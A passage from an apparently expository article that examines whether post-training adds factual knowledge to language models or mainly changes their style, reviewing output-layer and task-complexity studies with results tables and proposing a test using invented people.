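| None | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Learned through fine-tuning | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| Given in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so pretraining cannot be the only source of knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that earlier post-training helps a model learn new facts, but the evidence is weaker. The post-trained model's lead on two-step questions grew only from 15 points to 18 after it learned about the events. The lead was 37 points when the prompt included the event, so that the model had to use the fact but not store it.

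Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of post-training. A model's last step multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token. The researchers kept the rest of the base model fixed and trained only a change to this matrix:

$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

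They chose $\Delta W$ so that the base model's token probabilities matched those of the chat model as closely as possible. These are the results for Llama 2, where the TruthfulQA score counts answers that are both true and informative:

| Version | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B | Math, 7B | Math, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34% | 23% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base with the new output matrix | 66% | 55% | 14.0% | 22.6% |
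| Chat | 68% | 71% | 23.0% | 32.4% |

On TruthfulQA, the new matrix produced 94% of the chat model's improvement in the smaller model but only two-thirds in the larger one. Chen and colleagues conclude that much, but not all, of post-training is superficial.

However, their definition does not separate facts from style. If the hidden state contains evidence for both Monroe and Jefferson, a new output matrix could correct the answer by moving Jefferson ahead, and that change would count as superficial. The researchers also trained the matrix partly on the chat model's responses to TruthfulQA questions, so it may have learned how to answer questions about misconceptions. Scores on that test are therefore weak evidence about the recall of obscure facts.

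A more general definition comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure how much information someone must add to a model $\theta$ to reach a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program $P$ can use the model, but any prompts, training examples or extra weights it needs count toward the program's length. On this account, the hypothesis holds if short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without the model. For the base version of Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, reached 72.2% on grade-school math. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so such figures are upper limits on that length.

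Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that, under this definition, continued gains from more data do not refute the hypothesis, because very high scores may require much more information. They also see no reason to limit superficial changes to the output layer. When they trained only that layer, they got longer programs and lower scores than with other methods.

The main experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues covered math, translation and instruction following, not factual recall. A short program is harder to interpret for factual recall, because it could still add many facts. Encoding a birthday the model has not stored takes at least $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. A program of 151 kilobytes, which they treat as small, would therefore have room for about 140,000 birthdays, not counting the names.

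Measuring how the program's length grows with the number of facts would be more informative. If a model lacks 1,000 birthdays, the program needs at least 8,500 bits to supply them, and for 10,000 birthdays it needs at least 85,000. If the model has stored them, the same program could improve recall of both sets. The reinforcement learning studies suggest that the facts were stored in this sense, because training on some facts improved answers about others.

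### Stored knowledge and produced answers

The reinforcement learning results support the common view if "knowledge" means the facts stored in the weights, because the models improved on facts that this training had not supplied. They contradict it if "knowledge" means the answers a model readily gives, because accuracy on Natural Questions rose by more than half in all three of Yang and colleagues' main models.

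The claim about answers concerns what the model produces, so the results of reinforcement learning for recall are evidence against it. These results better fit a narrower claim, that pretraining limits which facts later training can bring out. The narrower claim does not cover fine-tuning that supplies new facts, such as the news events.

Researchers could test the narrower claim by adding facts about some invented people to a model's pretraining text and leaving out facts about others. They would then train the model to recall unrelated facts and test it on both groups. If pretraining sets the limit, accuracy should rise for the people in the text and stay at chance for the rest.
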